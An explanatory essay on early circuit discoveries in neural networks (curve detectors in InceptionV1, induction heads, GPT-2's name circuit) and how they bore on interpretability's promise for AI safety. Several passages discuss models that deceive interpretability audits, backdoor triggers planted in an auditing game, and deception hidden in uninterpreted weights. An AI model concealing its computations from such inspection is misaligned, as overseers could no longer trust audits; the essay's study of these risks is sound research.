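# How a few early circuit discoveries shaped expectations of interpretability for AI safety

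## What is a circuit, and how was understanding one supposed to make AI safer?

Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Researchers often call this reverse engineering because they try to recover the algorithm a trained network carries out, in terms a person can follow. It is part of explainable AI, a wider field in which much of the work is on identifying which parts of an input drove a particular output. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) explains that mechanistic interpretability instead looks for the causal roles of the parts inside the network.

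Between 2020 and 2023, four case studies became the standard examples of circuits. Researchers explained neurons that detect curves in an image classifier, components of language models that continue repeated text ("induction heads"), the part of the language model GPT-2 small that works out who receives something in a sentence, and a tiny network that had learned to add numbers the way hours add on a clock. The results suggested that people could understand neural networks piece by piece. Many readers also took them as a sign that this would help make AI safe, a hope that had been published before any of the four studies.

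### The parts of a network

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each neuron in a layer takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple fixed rule to the sum, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is the neuron's activation, which changes with the input. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. Developers design only the training process, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers almost never understand the mechanisms it produces.

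Today's language models are mostly transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a long list of numbers for each. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this list the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel. The list is a running total that every layer reads from and adds to. Ordinary neurons work on one token at a time. Attention heads move information between tokens by reading from the streams of some earlier tokens and writing into the current one. When a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", some head has to carry information about the Colosseum forward to the last word, because the model makes its prediction there.

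### Features, circuits and the trouble with neurons

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, usually as a direction in its activations, meaning a particular weighted mix of neurons. In the simplest case, the mix is a single neuron, such as one that responds to floppy ears. Features are hard to define exactly. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions and worked with the idea that a feature is a property that a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron to, though they acknowledged that this is slightly circular.

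A circuit is a part of a neural network, made of features or components and the connections between them, that carries out an identifiable computation. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the essay that opened the Circuits series, gives the example of a neuron that detects cars in InceptionV1, an image classifier. The neuron takes input from features in earlier layers, and its weights make it respond more strongly to windows at the top of the patch of image it covers and wheels at the bottom. Anyone who knows what the earlier features are can see this pattern in the weights.

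Researchers have since come to use the word "circuit" more loosely. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka define a circuit as the minimal subgraph responsible for a task, but Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, observe that much of the literature uses the word for any collection of components responsible for a behaviour, without claiming that it is the smallest. In this looser sense, a researcher can identify a circuit as a list of attention heads that matter before knowing what each head computes.

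Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, which makes single neurons less convenient as building blocks. One neuron in InceptionV1 fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Olah and colleagues found no trait that all three share. Polysemantic neurons also make weights harder to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 connections that nobody can consider separately.

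The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many of them. InceptionV1 does something like this with cars. It has a clean car detector in one layer, but in the next layer it spreads the car feature across neurons that mostly detect dogs. Cars and dogs seldom appear together, so later layers can usually separate the two.

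Elhage, Hume and colleagues reproduced the effect in a network small enough to see whole. They trained it to squeeze five features through two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active all the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent from 80 per cent of inputs, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90 per cent it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Some arithmetic shows why that can work. If feature $i$ has value $f_i$ and direction $w_i$, the layer holds the sum $h = \sum_i f_i w_i$, and reading feature $i$ back along its own direction (taking arrows of length one) gives

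$$w_i \cdot h = f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} f_j \,(w_i \cdot w_j).$$

The second term is interference. In a regular pentagon, one active feature of value 1 produces false readings of about 0.31 on its two neighbours and −0.81 on the other two. ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, and a small negative offset removes the 0.31s but also shrinks the true reading. This depends on features rarely being active, because the interference from several active at once would add up.

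Polysemantic neurons alone don't prove superposition, however. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that two features in a two-neuron layer can have directions at right angles, with no overlap, and still make both neurons look polysemantic if those directions are rotated away from the neuron axes. They therefore define superposition as features having overlapping directions that a decoder can still read back.

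### Testing what a part does

If a neuron fires for wheels, the network doesn't necessarily use it to recognise cars. To test whether it does, researchers intervene by changing the neuron's activity and checking how the network's output changes.

Ablation is the blunter way of doing so. The researcher neutralises a component by overwriting its activations with zeros, or with their average over a dataset, and sees what the network loses. Suppose that zeroing one layer stops a model from answering "Rome" to "The Colosseum is in". The layer mattered, but the result doesn't show what it contributed. It might have carried the fact that the sentence is in English, that it concerns a location, or that the landmark is the Colosseum.

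Activation patching narrows this down by copying activations from one run of a model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate it with the same sentence. A researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting one layer's activations with the saved ones. If "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome", that layer processes something specific to the landmark, since the prompts are otherwise the same. The researcher repeats this for every layer. Replacing the Louvre sentence with an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would instead locate where the model represents which language the text is in.

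The direction of the copying determines what the experiment tests. Copying activations from a corrupted prompt into a clean one tests whether a component is necessary, and copying from clean to corrupted tests whether it is sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. An attention head copies "Nobel" across to the position of "Peace", and a neuron then combines the two words. The necessity test finds both the head and the neuron, but the sufficiency test finds only the neuron, because a restored neuron already contains whatever the head contributed. The necessity test can in turn miss redundant components, because knocking out either one alone changes nothing. Real models have backup heads, which take over when a researcher disables the usual ones. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case where the backup compensated for about 70 per cent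 of the loss.

To check a whole circuit, researchers neutralise everything outside it and see whether the behaviour survives. A circuit's faithfulness is how well it reproduces the full model's behaviour on its own. The test result holds only for the kind of prompts used, and it can also depend on technique. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that, in models of up to 6 billion parameters, different ways of corrupting the prompt and measuring the output led to different interpretability results.

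### The safety case in 2019

In November 2019, before the Circuits articles, *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) gave an early and influential account of how interpretability could make AI safer. It described the views of Chris Olah, who then led the interpretability team at OpenAI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work.) Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher, warned that the account was his own interpretation, though Olah accepted it as fairly accurate. It contains four theories of impact, which are explanations of how a line of research would reduce the risk from AI. Olah ranked them by importance.

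The top proposed use was auditing, in which developers would use interpretability tools to check what a system had learned before releasing it. If it had learned a dangerous proxy for the intended goal, they could discard it and train another. Olah wanted tools that would catch such problems reliably rather than by luck, and his team measured progress with an "auditing game". One researcher alters a network so that, for example, it labels any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A second researcher then has to work out what changed using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes.

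Olah said auditing should help as long as the AI isn't actively trying to deceive the tools. That is a large exception, because a system that behaves well under inspection so it can pursue other aims later is among the things safety researchers fear most. The game doesn't test this case, because the only adversary is the person who tampered with the network, and the network itself does nothing to hide the change.

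Olah also hoped that understanding why a model works would let engineers design the next one deliberately, with a better idea of how it might fail, instead of improving models mostly by trial and error. He expected norms to change as well. People who have only seen bridges made by piling up wood don't know what to worry about in a bigger bridge, but people who have seen a structural analysis will notice when one is missing. Olah agreed that better design would also speed up AI progress, but argued that it would do so much only if design from understanding could beat automated search, in which case the field would also shift towards a safer way of working.

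The third idea was to give a model feedback on how it reached its answers as well as on the answers themselves. Training could then penalise a right answer reached for a bad reason. Olah and his co-authors had already warned in earlier work that training against an interpretability tool may produce a model that merely looks right when examined with that tool.

Olah ranked "microscope AI" last. A microscope would be a model trained only to predict, which people would never use to perform tasks. Instead, they would examine its internals to find out what it had learned. Olah liked to contrast Google Translate, which produces translations, with an imagined interface to all the linguistic knowledge inside it. Most developers who aim at AGI expect to build agents, systems that act in the world. Olah agreed that agents would probably outcompete microscopes, so he placed most of his hopes elsewhere.

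### Decompiling a network, and the curve

All four routes assume that very strong interpretability is possible, a belief that set Olah apart from many of his colleagues in AI safety. He compared such interpretability to decompilation, in which an engineer turns a compiled program back into readable code. The code recovered from a network might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a large operating system, but he thought it could be faithful to the network and still understandable if people were willing to inspect every neuron.

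Olah (2022) spelled out the comparison in a later note, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*. A network's weights correspond to the compiled program, its activations to the computer's memory, and its neurons or feature directions to the program's variables. The comparison is attractive because code describes what a program does on every possible input, so no one has to try them all. But people can't follow code if they can't tell its variables apart, and polysemantic neurons put researchers in that position. Olah expected the work to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program.

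Olah conjectured how interpretability would change as models got stronger, and drew it as a curve. Very simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger ones are hard, he thought, because they lack the capacity to represent the right concepts and learn muddled ones instead. He expected models to become easier to understand as they improved further, up to about human level, after which their concepts would stay crisp but grow alien to us. His evidence was that InceptionV1 seemed easier to interpret than AlexNet, an earlier and weaker image classifier. If the curve is right, models become easier to interpret as AI approaches the level where safety matters most.

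Olah later wrote, in a reply to the discussion post *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?*, that he had made the graph for a talk in about 2017 to convey a vague intuition, and that people shouldn't take it too seriously. He still saw some trend in image models, though an unsystematic one, and he listed other possible causes, including differences in superposition and quirks of vision models. In the same discussion Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, doubted that the curve fits language models at all. Tiny image models had turned out to be very hard to interpret, but tiny transformers were fairly easy, and large ones were harder.

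### Four separate claims

The 2019 case needs four things to be true:

1. Circuits exist: networks contain parts that carry out identifiable computations.
2. Finding them is tractable: people can locate and check these parts with a realistic amount of work.
3. The method scales: it keeps working on large models, on messy behaviours and on the full range of inputs.
4. The result helps safety: what researchers learn lets someone prevent or catch a harm they would otherwise have missed.

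A clean case study is mainly evidence that circuits exist and that researchers can find them. Suppose a researcher has traced the car detector perfectly, from windows and wheels to the finished feature, and someone has altered the same network, as in the auditing game, so that it labels a dog beside a cat as a rifle. Understanding the car circuit wouldn't help the researcher discover the alteration. An auditor must either examine everything in the network that might matter or have a reliable way to know where to look, and understanding one circuit isn't enough for either.

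Olah has described a case in which his own explanation failed. In the early days of Anthropic, the AI company where he went on to work, he studied how language models do arithmetic by looking only at arithmetic expressions. He quickly found interesting patterns and partial explanations. But when he went back to the full range of training text, he found that the components he thought he had explained also did other things, which were often their main role. The investigation was casual, by his own description, and he still suspected that there was a neat explanation obscured by superposition. But he most wanted to know whether a model would stay safe on inputs unlike those anyone had tested, and he couldn't learn that from an explanation that held only for arithmetic expressions.

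## What did the curve-detector studies show, and what did their authors claim?

Olah had studied an earlier subject far more thoroughly, a family of ten neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to curves. In March 2020, he and his colleagues at OpenAI made these neurons the lead example in *Zoom In*, and they continued writing about them over the next year in Distill, an online machine-learning journal. They had guessed that the ten neurons would take a week to understand, but they spent months on them.

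### Three speculative claims

Olah and colleagues built the essay around three claims. The first is that features are the fundamental units of neural networks, correspond to directions in a layer's activations, and can be studied rigorously. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which can also be studied rigorously. The third, universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different networks, even ones that learn different tasks.

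The authors called these claims "deliberately speculative". They borrowed the format from the biologist Theodor Schwann, who set out an early cell theory in three claims in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, but the third, that cells form in the way crystals do, was badly wrong. The authors thought it useful to state a strong version of what they believed, even if part of it also turned out to be wrong. They also meant the claims partly as advice on how to study networks. That makes the first claim hard to refute, because features could be a convenient unit for researchers without being fundamental to the network.

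At the time, researchers disagreed about whether individual neurons represented anything meaningful. Some thought it almost too obvious to discuss that they did. Others suspected that image classifiers respond mostly to texture, and that a supposed dog-head detector might be responding to something that merely correlates with dog heads. Curves were a good test case because they are only modestly more complex than edges. Nearly everyone accepted that networks detect edges, but many doubted that they detect ears or cars. Test curves are also easy to draw on a computer.

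### What the neurons respond to

The ten curve detectors are in an early layer of InceptionV1 called mixed3b. Each responds to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels and has its own preferred orientation. Together, their orientations span the full circle. They fire more when the two sides of the curve differ in colour. InceptionV1 was trained only to sort photographs into categories, such as breeds of dog, and the curve detectors formed during that training.

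The essay gives seven lines of evidence that these neurons really detect curves:

1. When an algorithm adjusts an image to make one of the neurons fire as strongly as possible, the result is a picture of curves.
2. The photographs that make the neuron fire strongly contain curves in the expected orientation.
3. Computer-drawn curves make it fire when they are close to that orientation. Straight lines and sharp corners don't make it fire strongly.
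4. If a researcher gradually rotates a photograph that excites one detector, that detector stops firing and the next one in the family starts.
5. The weights leading into the neuron amount to a recognisable method for detecting curves.
6. Later neurons that take input from the detectors respond to shapes such as circles and spirals, and use the detectors in the way one would expect.
7. A person who understands the method can set the weights by hand and get neurons that behave much like the originals.

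These methods make up for one another's weaknesses. The artificially generated image shows that curves cause the neuron to fire, because the algorithm added everything in the image to increase that firing, but the image may be nothing like the network's usual inputs. Photographs are typical inputs, but each contains many things at once. Many of the photographs that activate one detector most strongly show clocks, so a careless researcher might conclude that it detects clocks. Drawn curves rule this out, because the detector fires for them even though they contain no clocks.

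Weak activations are harder to explain. Nick Cammarata, a member of the team, sorted more than 800 images by hand for one detector without seeing how strongly the neuron had responded to them. His labels matched the strong activations well, but those are rare. The neuron fires in about 11 per cent of cases, usually weakly, and Cammarata often found no curve in the images that activated it weakly. When the team weighted activations by their size, clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of the total. A closer analysis of what had excited the neuron revealed faint curves that Cammarata had missed, so some of the remainder was human error. The team attributed the rest to further labelling errors and noisy images, which is plausible but much less certain than the result for strong activations.

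Olah and colleagues concluded that these neurons fire in response to curves, that each responds to its own orientation, and that anything else that activates them must be rare or have a weaker effect. A rare second trigger, which they didn't rule out, hardly matters to a scientist who wants to know what the neuron mostly does. It matters much more to an auditor, because someone who tampers with a network, as in Olah's auditing game, may well pick a trigger that seldom comes up.

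### Reading a curve off the weights

A curve detector gets most of its input from simpler curve and line detectors in earlier layers. The connection from one early curve detector to one later detector is a five-by-five grid of weights, one for each nearby position where the early detector might fire. Leaving out one intermediate ReLU, as the team did, the later neuron's activation at position $p$ is

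$$y(p) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(b + \sum_k \sum_d W_k(d)\, a_k(p+d)\Big),$$

where $a_k(p+d)$ is how strongly early detector $k$ fires at distance $d$ from $p$, $W_k(d)$ is the weight for that position, and $b$ is a constant.

When the early and later detectors have the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid $W_k$ form a curve, surrounded by small negative or zero weights. The later neuron therefore fires when the early detector responds to matching pieces of curve all along a longer arc. When the two detectors have opposite orientations, the weights along the arc are negative. These negative weights help because early curve detectors also respond faintly to curves that face the wrong way. Such a curve sends the later neuron a weak positive signal from the early detector that shares its orientation, but a strong negative signal from the one with the opposite orientation, so the later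 neuron should not fire. The detectors in mixed3b do lack the faint false response.

The same design repeats around the circle. In the next curve detector, the whole pattern of weights has turned by one step. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, called this equivariance: rotating the image has the same effect as rearranging the neurons. If $f(x)$ lists the ten activations for an image $x$, and $g$ is a turn by a tenth of a circle, then approximately

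$$f(g \cdot x) = g \cdot f(x),$$

where $g$ on the right moves each activation one place along the list.

Symmetry greatly reduces the work, because a researcher who understands one detector nearly understands all ten, and many of the neurons that feed them also come in rotated copies. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who reviewed the series in the Alignment Newsletter in 2021, estimated that symmetry cut the work about 50-fold. He wondered whether language had anything similar or whether vision was special, in which case curves would have been an unusually easy subject. The published example was also easier to understand than most of the network. The authors acknowledged choosing four detectors with clean weights and even spacing to make the pattern as simple as possible to teach.

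The authors also trained a new network in which half the neurons had to come in 16 rotated copies. It classified images very badly because nobody had tuned it, but it still learned curve detectors. They counted this as a successful prediction. It was a fairly weak one, because the design guaranteed the rotated copies and left open only whether some of them would detect curves.

More recent work questions whether the ten neurons are ten separate features. Orientation varies continuously, so a curve can point anywhere on the circle, and each neuron covers only part of it. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) reports that single neurons split this circle into fragments, as do the features found by sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to reconstruct a model's activations from a few active features in a large learned dictionary. A method that treats a group of directions as one feature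 recovered the whole circle. It also explained why some curve neurons respond the same way to a curve and to the same curve rotated by 180 degrees: they respond to a part of the signal that repeats twice per rotation. These results count against the first claim in its simplest form, in which each basic unit is a single direction, but not against the discovery that InceptionV1 detects curves.

### A replacement written by hand

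Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, described how the network builds its curve detectors from the pixels up. The first filters respond to edges and stripes at particular angles. The network combines these into rough line detectors, then into detectors for clearer lines and early curves, and finally into the full curve detectors. The circuit has around 50,000 parameters, nearly all of them weights.

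The team then rebuilt the curve circuit by hand. In a conference talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) called this a "clean room" reimplementation, a software term for rebuilding a program without copying its code. He wrote a small Python program that filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers. According to the Alignment Newsletter, he set the weights without looking at the original network. The team tested both versions on drawn curves, and the handmade neurons responded approximately as the originals did across a range of radii and orientations.

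Asking people to build something is a good way to test whether they understand it, because they can wrongly convince themselves that they do. Shah thought the result showed that at least one author really did understand the curve detectors, but he noted that the handmade version coped less well with changes in colour and texture. Olah's explanation had captured the geometry of curve detection better than it had captured whatever makes detection reliable on real photographs.

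The comparison used drawn curves, so it shows that Olah's method is enough to produce the main behaviour, but not that the original neurons do nothing else. The neurons may also depend on small weights that the explanation leaves out, and a test using only curves wouldn't reveal a rare second function.

Tests on drawn curves also cannot show whether the rest of InceptionV1 could work with the handmade neurons. Later layers learned to use the original neurons and may have adapted to quirks that have little to do with curves. To find out, a researcher would have to put the handmade neurons into the network and measure how well it still classified photographs. Even if it lost no accuracy, that would confirm the explanation of only one small family of neurons in a network with about 10,000.

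### How much of the network the team understood

The researchers' excitement is understandable. They wrote in *Zoom In* that they had "expected to find something quite messy" and had instead found "beautiful rich structures, often with symmetry to them". They also found neurons that respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and smooth areas on the other, as at the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. These high-low frequency detectors puzzled them at first, but the same seven methods worked with some adjustment. In one way this is more persuasive than the curve result, because nobody had been looking for high-low frequency detectors, while researchers who look for curves may see them too readily.

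The plan was to do this for a whole network. Distill's page for the series described going through InceptionV1 neuron by neuron, and suggested that 10,000 neurons was a lot but manageable for a group. It also labelled the articles early-stage exploratory research. In his 2020 talk, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of the neurons quite well, including around 80 per cent of those in early vision. If early vision means the first five layers, which contain 1,056 neurons, then by his figures the team understood only about a quarter of the rest. He also said that "no human being understands any non-trivial neural network", and challenged the field to produce a full account of InceptionV1.

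The authors acknowledged several obstacles. They called polysemantic neurons a major challenge for their approach. InceptionV1 spreads its car feature over dog detectors, which suggested that the mixing wasn't just an accident. Even the curve detectors had many small incoming weights that the authors couldn't explain. They saw no sign that these weights added up to a second cause of firing, but they hadn't traced them all. In his talk, Olah also raised a broader doubt about the first claim. Some networks, such as ones that had learned to play Atari games, seemed largely not to form meaningful features, and he listed the reason as an open question.

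Universality had the weakest support, and Olah and colleagues described their evidence for it as anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in four image classifiers (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50), and had seen some low-level features form in networks trained on a different set of photographs. All of these networks process images, and the features come from early layers, where similarity is least surprising. Matching features is also difficult because neurons that detect different things, such as fur and dogs' bodies, will often fire together. They wanted researchers to identify several features carefully in many networks and then check whether the same pattern of weights connects them, which nobody had yet done.

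They thought circuits research would become a different kind of project, but not collapse, if universality proved false. If universality is true in its strongest form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features and use it on every new network. If it's mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a few important models and hope that those models stop changing every year. This affects whether the method can scale, because months of work on ten neurons are much easier to justify if the results carry over to the next model.

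### From circuits to behaviour

The authors wanted interpretability to work more like a natural science, with claims about networks that experiments can refute. Networks are so complicated that claims about everything they do are hard to get right. A claim about a small circuit is easier to check, because anyone who understands the circuit should be able to predict what changing its weights will do. For example, Olah said in his talk that when the team removed a neuron that detects right-facing heads and necks, InceptionV1 began to misclassify animals that faced right.

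Olah and colleagues conceded that this rigour has a drawback, since claims about circuits are "much smaller in scope than overall model behavior". But they thought that, with enough effort, researchers could break claims about behaviour down into claims about circuits, and that claims about circuits would then be a foundation for the rest of interpretability.

This step matters most for safety, but it was still only a hope. In the experiment with right-facing animals, the team started from a neuron they already understood and predicted what would happen without it. An auditor looking for an unknown fault has no such neuron to start from.

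The essay's title refers to moments when scientists "zoomed in", as when microscopes revealed cells. According to the essay, microscopes had languished as scientific instruments for about fifty years until Robert Hooke published *Micrographia*, a book of drawings that included the first picture of a cell. The comparison was partly a defence against colleagues who thought this kind of research too qualitative to be scientific, since Hooke's discovery was also qualitative and it changed biology.

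The analogy with cell biology works as a defence of careful looking, but it is less helpful for predicting behaviour from circuits. The authors pointed out that cell biology is a different kind of inquiry from zoology, not just a more careful version of it. By the same reasoning, a biologist can know a great deal about an animal's cells and still be unable to predict what the animal will do next.

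Readers on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, soon raised similar worries. One asked what an interpretability tool would look like for Conway's Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on and off by a simple rule. Anyone can work out what a single square will do next, but the only obvious way to find out whether it will be on after a million steps is to run the simulation. Another reader replied that a trained network differs from an arbitrary computation because it has learned from the real world, which is full of structures that recur and behave predictably, such as trees and cars. The network should reflect those structures. This is a good reason to expect meaningful features, but it is less clear that it makes the network's overall behaviour predictable.

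Another commenter doubted that networks work in clean steps. In very deep residual networks, each layer adjusts a running total, and the commenter thought this looked more like a continuous "massaging" of the data than a decision tree that a person could follow. Transformers have the same kind of running total.

The most direct safety objection came from a reader who feared that researchers might become very good at telling stories about 95 per cent of a network's weights while missing something important in the other 5 per cent, such as deception or a process that pursues its own goals. One respondent suggested rebuilding the understood part separately, as the team did with the curve detectors, and measuring how much performance fell without the rest. Another thought that anything so important would stay hidden only if the network were actively concealing it, and that developers could use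 partial transparency during training to steer the network away from deception before it began. A third reader wasn't convinced, because an important computation might just be hard to unravel. Researchers already struggled to interpret polysemantic neurons, even though nothing was trying to hide what those neurons did.

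## What did the language-model and arithmetic case studies add?

The curve detectors were found in an image classifier, InceptionV1, and nobody knew whether the same approach would work on language models. Transformers have attention heads, which InceptionV1 lacks, and their residual stream has no natural axes along which to look for features. Three studies published between December 2021 and January 2023 examined transformers and produced the other three standard examples: induction heads, the name circuit in GPT-2 small, and the network that learned clock arithmetic.

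### Induction heads

At Anthropic, Elhage, Olah and colleagues started with the simplest transformers they could, which had at most two layers and contained attention heads but no MLP layers (the layers of ordinary neurons). This was a drastic simplification, since MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. The team acknowledged that it had had much less success understanding MLP layers.

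If $x_i$ is the residual stream at token $i$, an attention head adds

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\big(x_i^{T} W_{QK}\, x_j\big).$$

For each token $i$, the attention weights $A_{ij}$ add up to 1, and each weight is the share of token $i$'s attention that goes to token $j$. The matrix $W_{QK}$ controls where the head attends and $W_{OV}$ controls what it copies from there, so researchers can study the two separately.

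In a one-layer model, researchers can multiply the weight matrices together and get a very long list of rules for what each head does with every combination of tokens. For example, if "keep" appeared earlier and the current word is "in", then "mind" becomes more likely. The rules also explain some of the model's mistakes. A head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because it stores the link from "keep" to the current word separately from the link from "keep" to the next word. But with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the copying table for a single head has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues thought no mystery remained about the algorithm, but they conceded that nobody could hold the whole model in their head.

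Two-layer models can do something more interesting, because heads in the second layer can use what heads in the first layer have written. Suppose a text contains token A followed by token B, and A later appears again, as when "Mrs Dursley" comes early in a story and the model has just read another "Mrs". The circuit works as follows:

1. At B, a first-layer head attends to the token just before it and copies information about A into B's residual stream.
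2. At the second A, a second-layer head compares the current token with the information copied to each earlier position. It finds a match at B, because B came straight after A.
3. The second head copies B to the current position. This raises B's logit, which is the score the model converts into a probability for each possible next token.

The second-layer head is the induction head. A one-layer model can't build this circuit, because step 2 needs the result of step 1.

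The rule should work whatever A and B are, so it is easy to test. Elhage and colleagues gave a model a random sequence of tokens, repeated three times, so that it could not rely on which words usually follow which. The induction heads still attended to the right places. The team also checked the weights with a statistic that measures how strongly a matrix matches or copies tokens, and all the induction heads had extreme scores for both. They acknowledged that the statistic is good evidence but not proof, because a matrix can score well and still make some of the tokens it supposedly copies less likely.

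This was a near-complete explanation of a very small model. The follow-up, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), made the much bolder proposal that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in large transformers too. In-context learning usually means picking up a task from examples in the prompt, but the paper used a broader measure, which was how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th.

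Olsson and colleagues also changed the definition of an induction head. Elhage and colleagues had identified these heads by their mechanism, which they worked out from the weights, but nobody could yet do this in models with MLP layers. The new definition counted any head that, on a repeated random sequence, attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raises that token's logit. This let Olsson and colleagues look for induction heads in a model with 13 billion parameters, though a head could now qualify without anyone knowing how it worked.

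"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" studied 34 language models and found an abrupt change early in training in those with more than one layer. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training text, their advantage in predicting the 500th token of a passage over the 50th rose from less than 0.15 nats (a unit of prediction error) to about 0.4. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the curve of average error showed a visible bump. One-layer models showed neither the jump in advantage nor the induction heads.

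The models' predictions changed as the induction-head explanation implies. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, models got much better at completing "Dursleys" when the name had appeared earlier. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. Many explanations would fit the improvements, but the new error is harder to explain without induction heads.

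Two things happening together still doesn't prove that one causes the other, so the team intervened. In its "smeared key" experiment, it changed the architecture so that each head could mix information from the previous token into the information it matches against:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1}.$$

Here $k_j$ is the vector that a head uses to decide how well token $j$ matches, and training sets the mixing share $\sigma(\alpha)$. This modification performs the function of the first head in the circuit, so one layer is enough. With smeared keys, one-layer models went through the abrupt change, as expected, and two-layer models went through it earlier than usual.

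The strongest evidence that induction heads produce in-context learning came from ablation. In small attention-only models, the heads seemed to account for almost all in-context learning, because removing them removed most of it. Removing them also reduced in-context learning in small models with MLP layers. "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" treated that result as only suggesting that the heads were responsible for most of it, since some might come from attention and MLP layers acting together.

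Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models. They also had only about 15 snapshots of each large model during training, so it meant less that induction heads formed at about the same time as in-context learning improved. They named a plausible rival explanation as well. The abrupt change might be the point at which a model learns to combine heads across layers, in which case induction heads would appear alongside other mechanisms that large models have room for. They therefore rated the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as "strong" and causal for small attention-only models, but "medium" and correlational for large ones.

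After the abrupt change, a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter model have roughly the same score, even though large models predict better throughout a text. Large models gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, and the score only compares the 50th token with the 500th. So even a complete explanation of the score would miss much of what large models do better with context.

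Olsson and colleagues found heads in their largest model that seemed to match meanings as well as exact tokens. One head that met the definition of an induction head also helped with translation, by attending to the English word whose French or German translation should come next. Another worked on lines such as "July lion" or "purple snake", each followed by a number for its category (month and animal, or colour and animal). It put about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier examples of the right category. The team couldn't reverse-engineer these heads, and a few examples can't establish how much in-context learning works this way. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a later experiment that removed induction heads from models of up to 3 billion parameters and found that they mattered greatly, though on artificial sequences.

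Olsson and colleagues made a modest case that their work was relevant to safety. In-context learning means that a model's behaviour can change after training, and some researchers feared that it might involve a hidden optimisation process with aims of its own. Olsson and colleagues saw no evidence of one. This is mildly reassuring about the small models, where they knew the main mechanism, but it is little evidence about the large ones.

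### How GPT-2 small finds Mary

Induction heads are general-purpose components, and the strongest results about them came from models with no practical use. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to explain a complete behaviour in a real language model. They chose GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each.

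The task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with the indirect object, here "Mary". The team generated sentences from 15 templates, using 100 first names and short lists of places and objects. It measured success by the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the other name. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small's logit difference averaged 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name. The model gave the right name the higher logit 99.3 per cent of the time.

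A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out the one that appears twice and giving the one that's left. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads, in seven classes, that do roughly this:

1. At "went", the word after the first "John", two previous-token heads copy information about "John" one place forward.
2. At the second "John", three duplicate-token heads attend back to the first "John". Four induction heads attend to "went", using the information that the previous-token heads left there. Both classes signal that the name is a repeat and where it appeared before.
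3. At the final word, "to", four S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) attend to the second "John" and pick up this signal. They use it to turn the next class of heads away from the first "John".
4. Also at "to", three name-mover heads attend mainly to "Mary" and copy the name to the output.
5. Two negative name-mover heads do the opposite and make "Mary" less likely. The team speculated that they limit the cost of confident mistakes.
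6. Eight backup name-mover heads contribute little in normal operation, but most of them copy the name if a researcher removes the regular name movers.

The team traced the circuit backward from the output, first finding the heads that directly affect it, then the heads that affect those, and so on. They used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes what one head sends to a chosen destination while holding the other heads fixed. The replacement activations came from sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so no name was repeated. If changing a path sharply reduced the logit difference, that path carried information the model needed.

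The researchers also tested what each class of attention head does. For instance, they calculated what a name mover head would output if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

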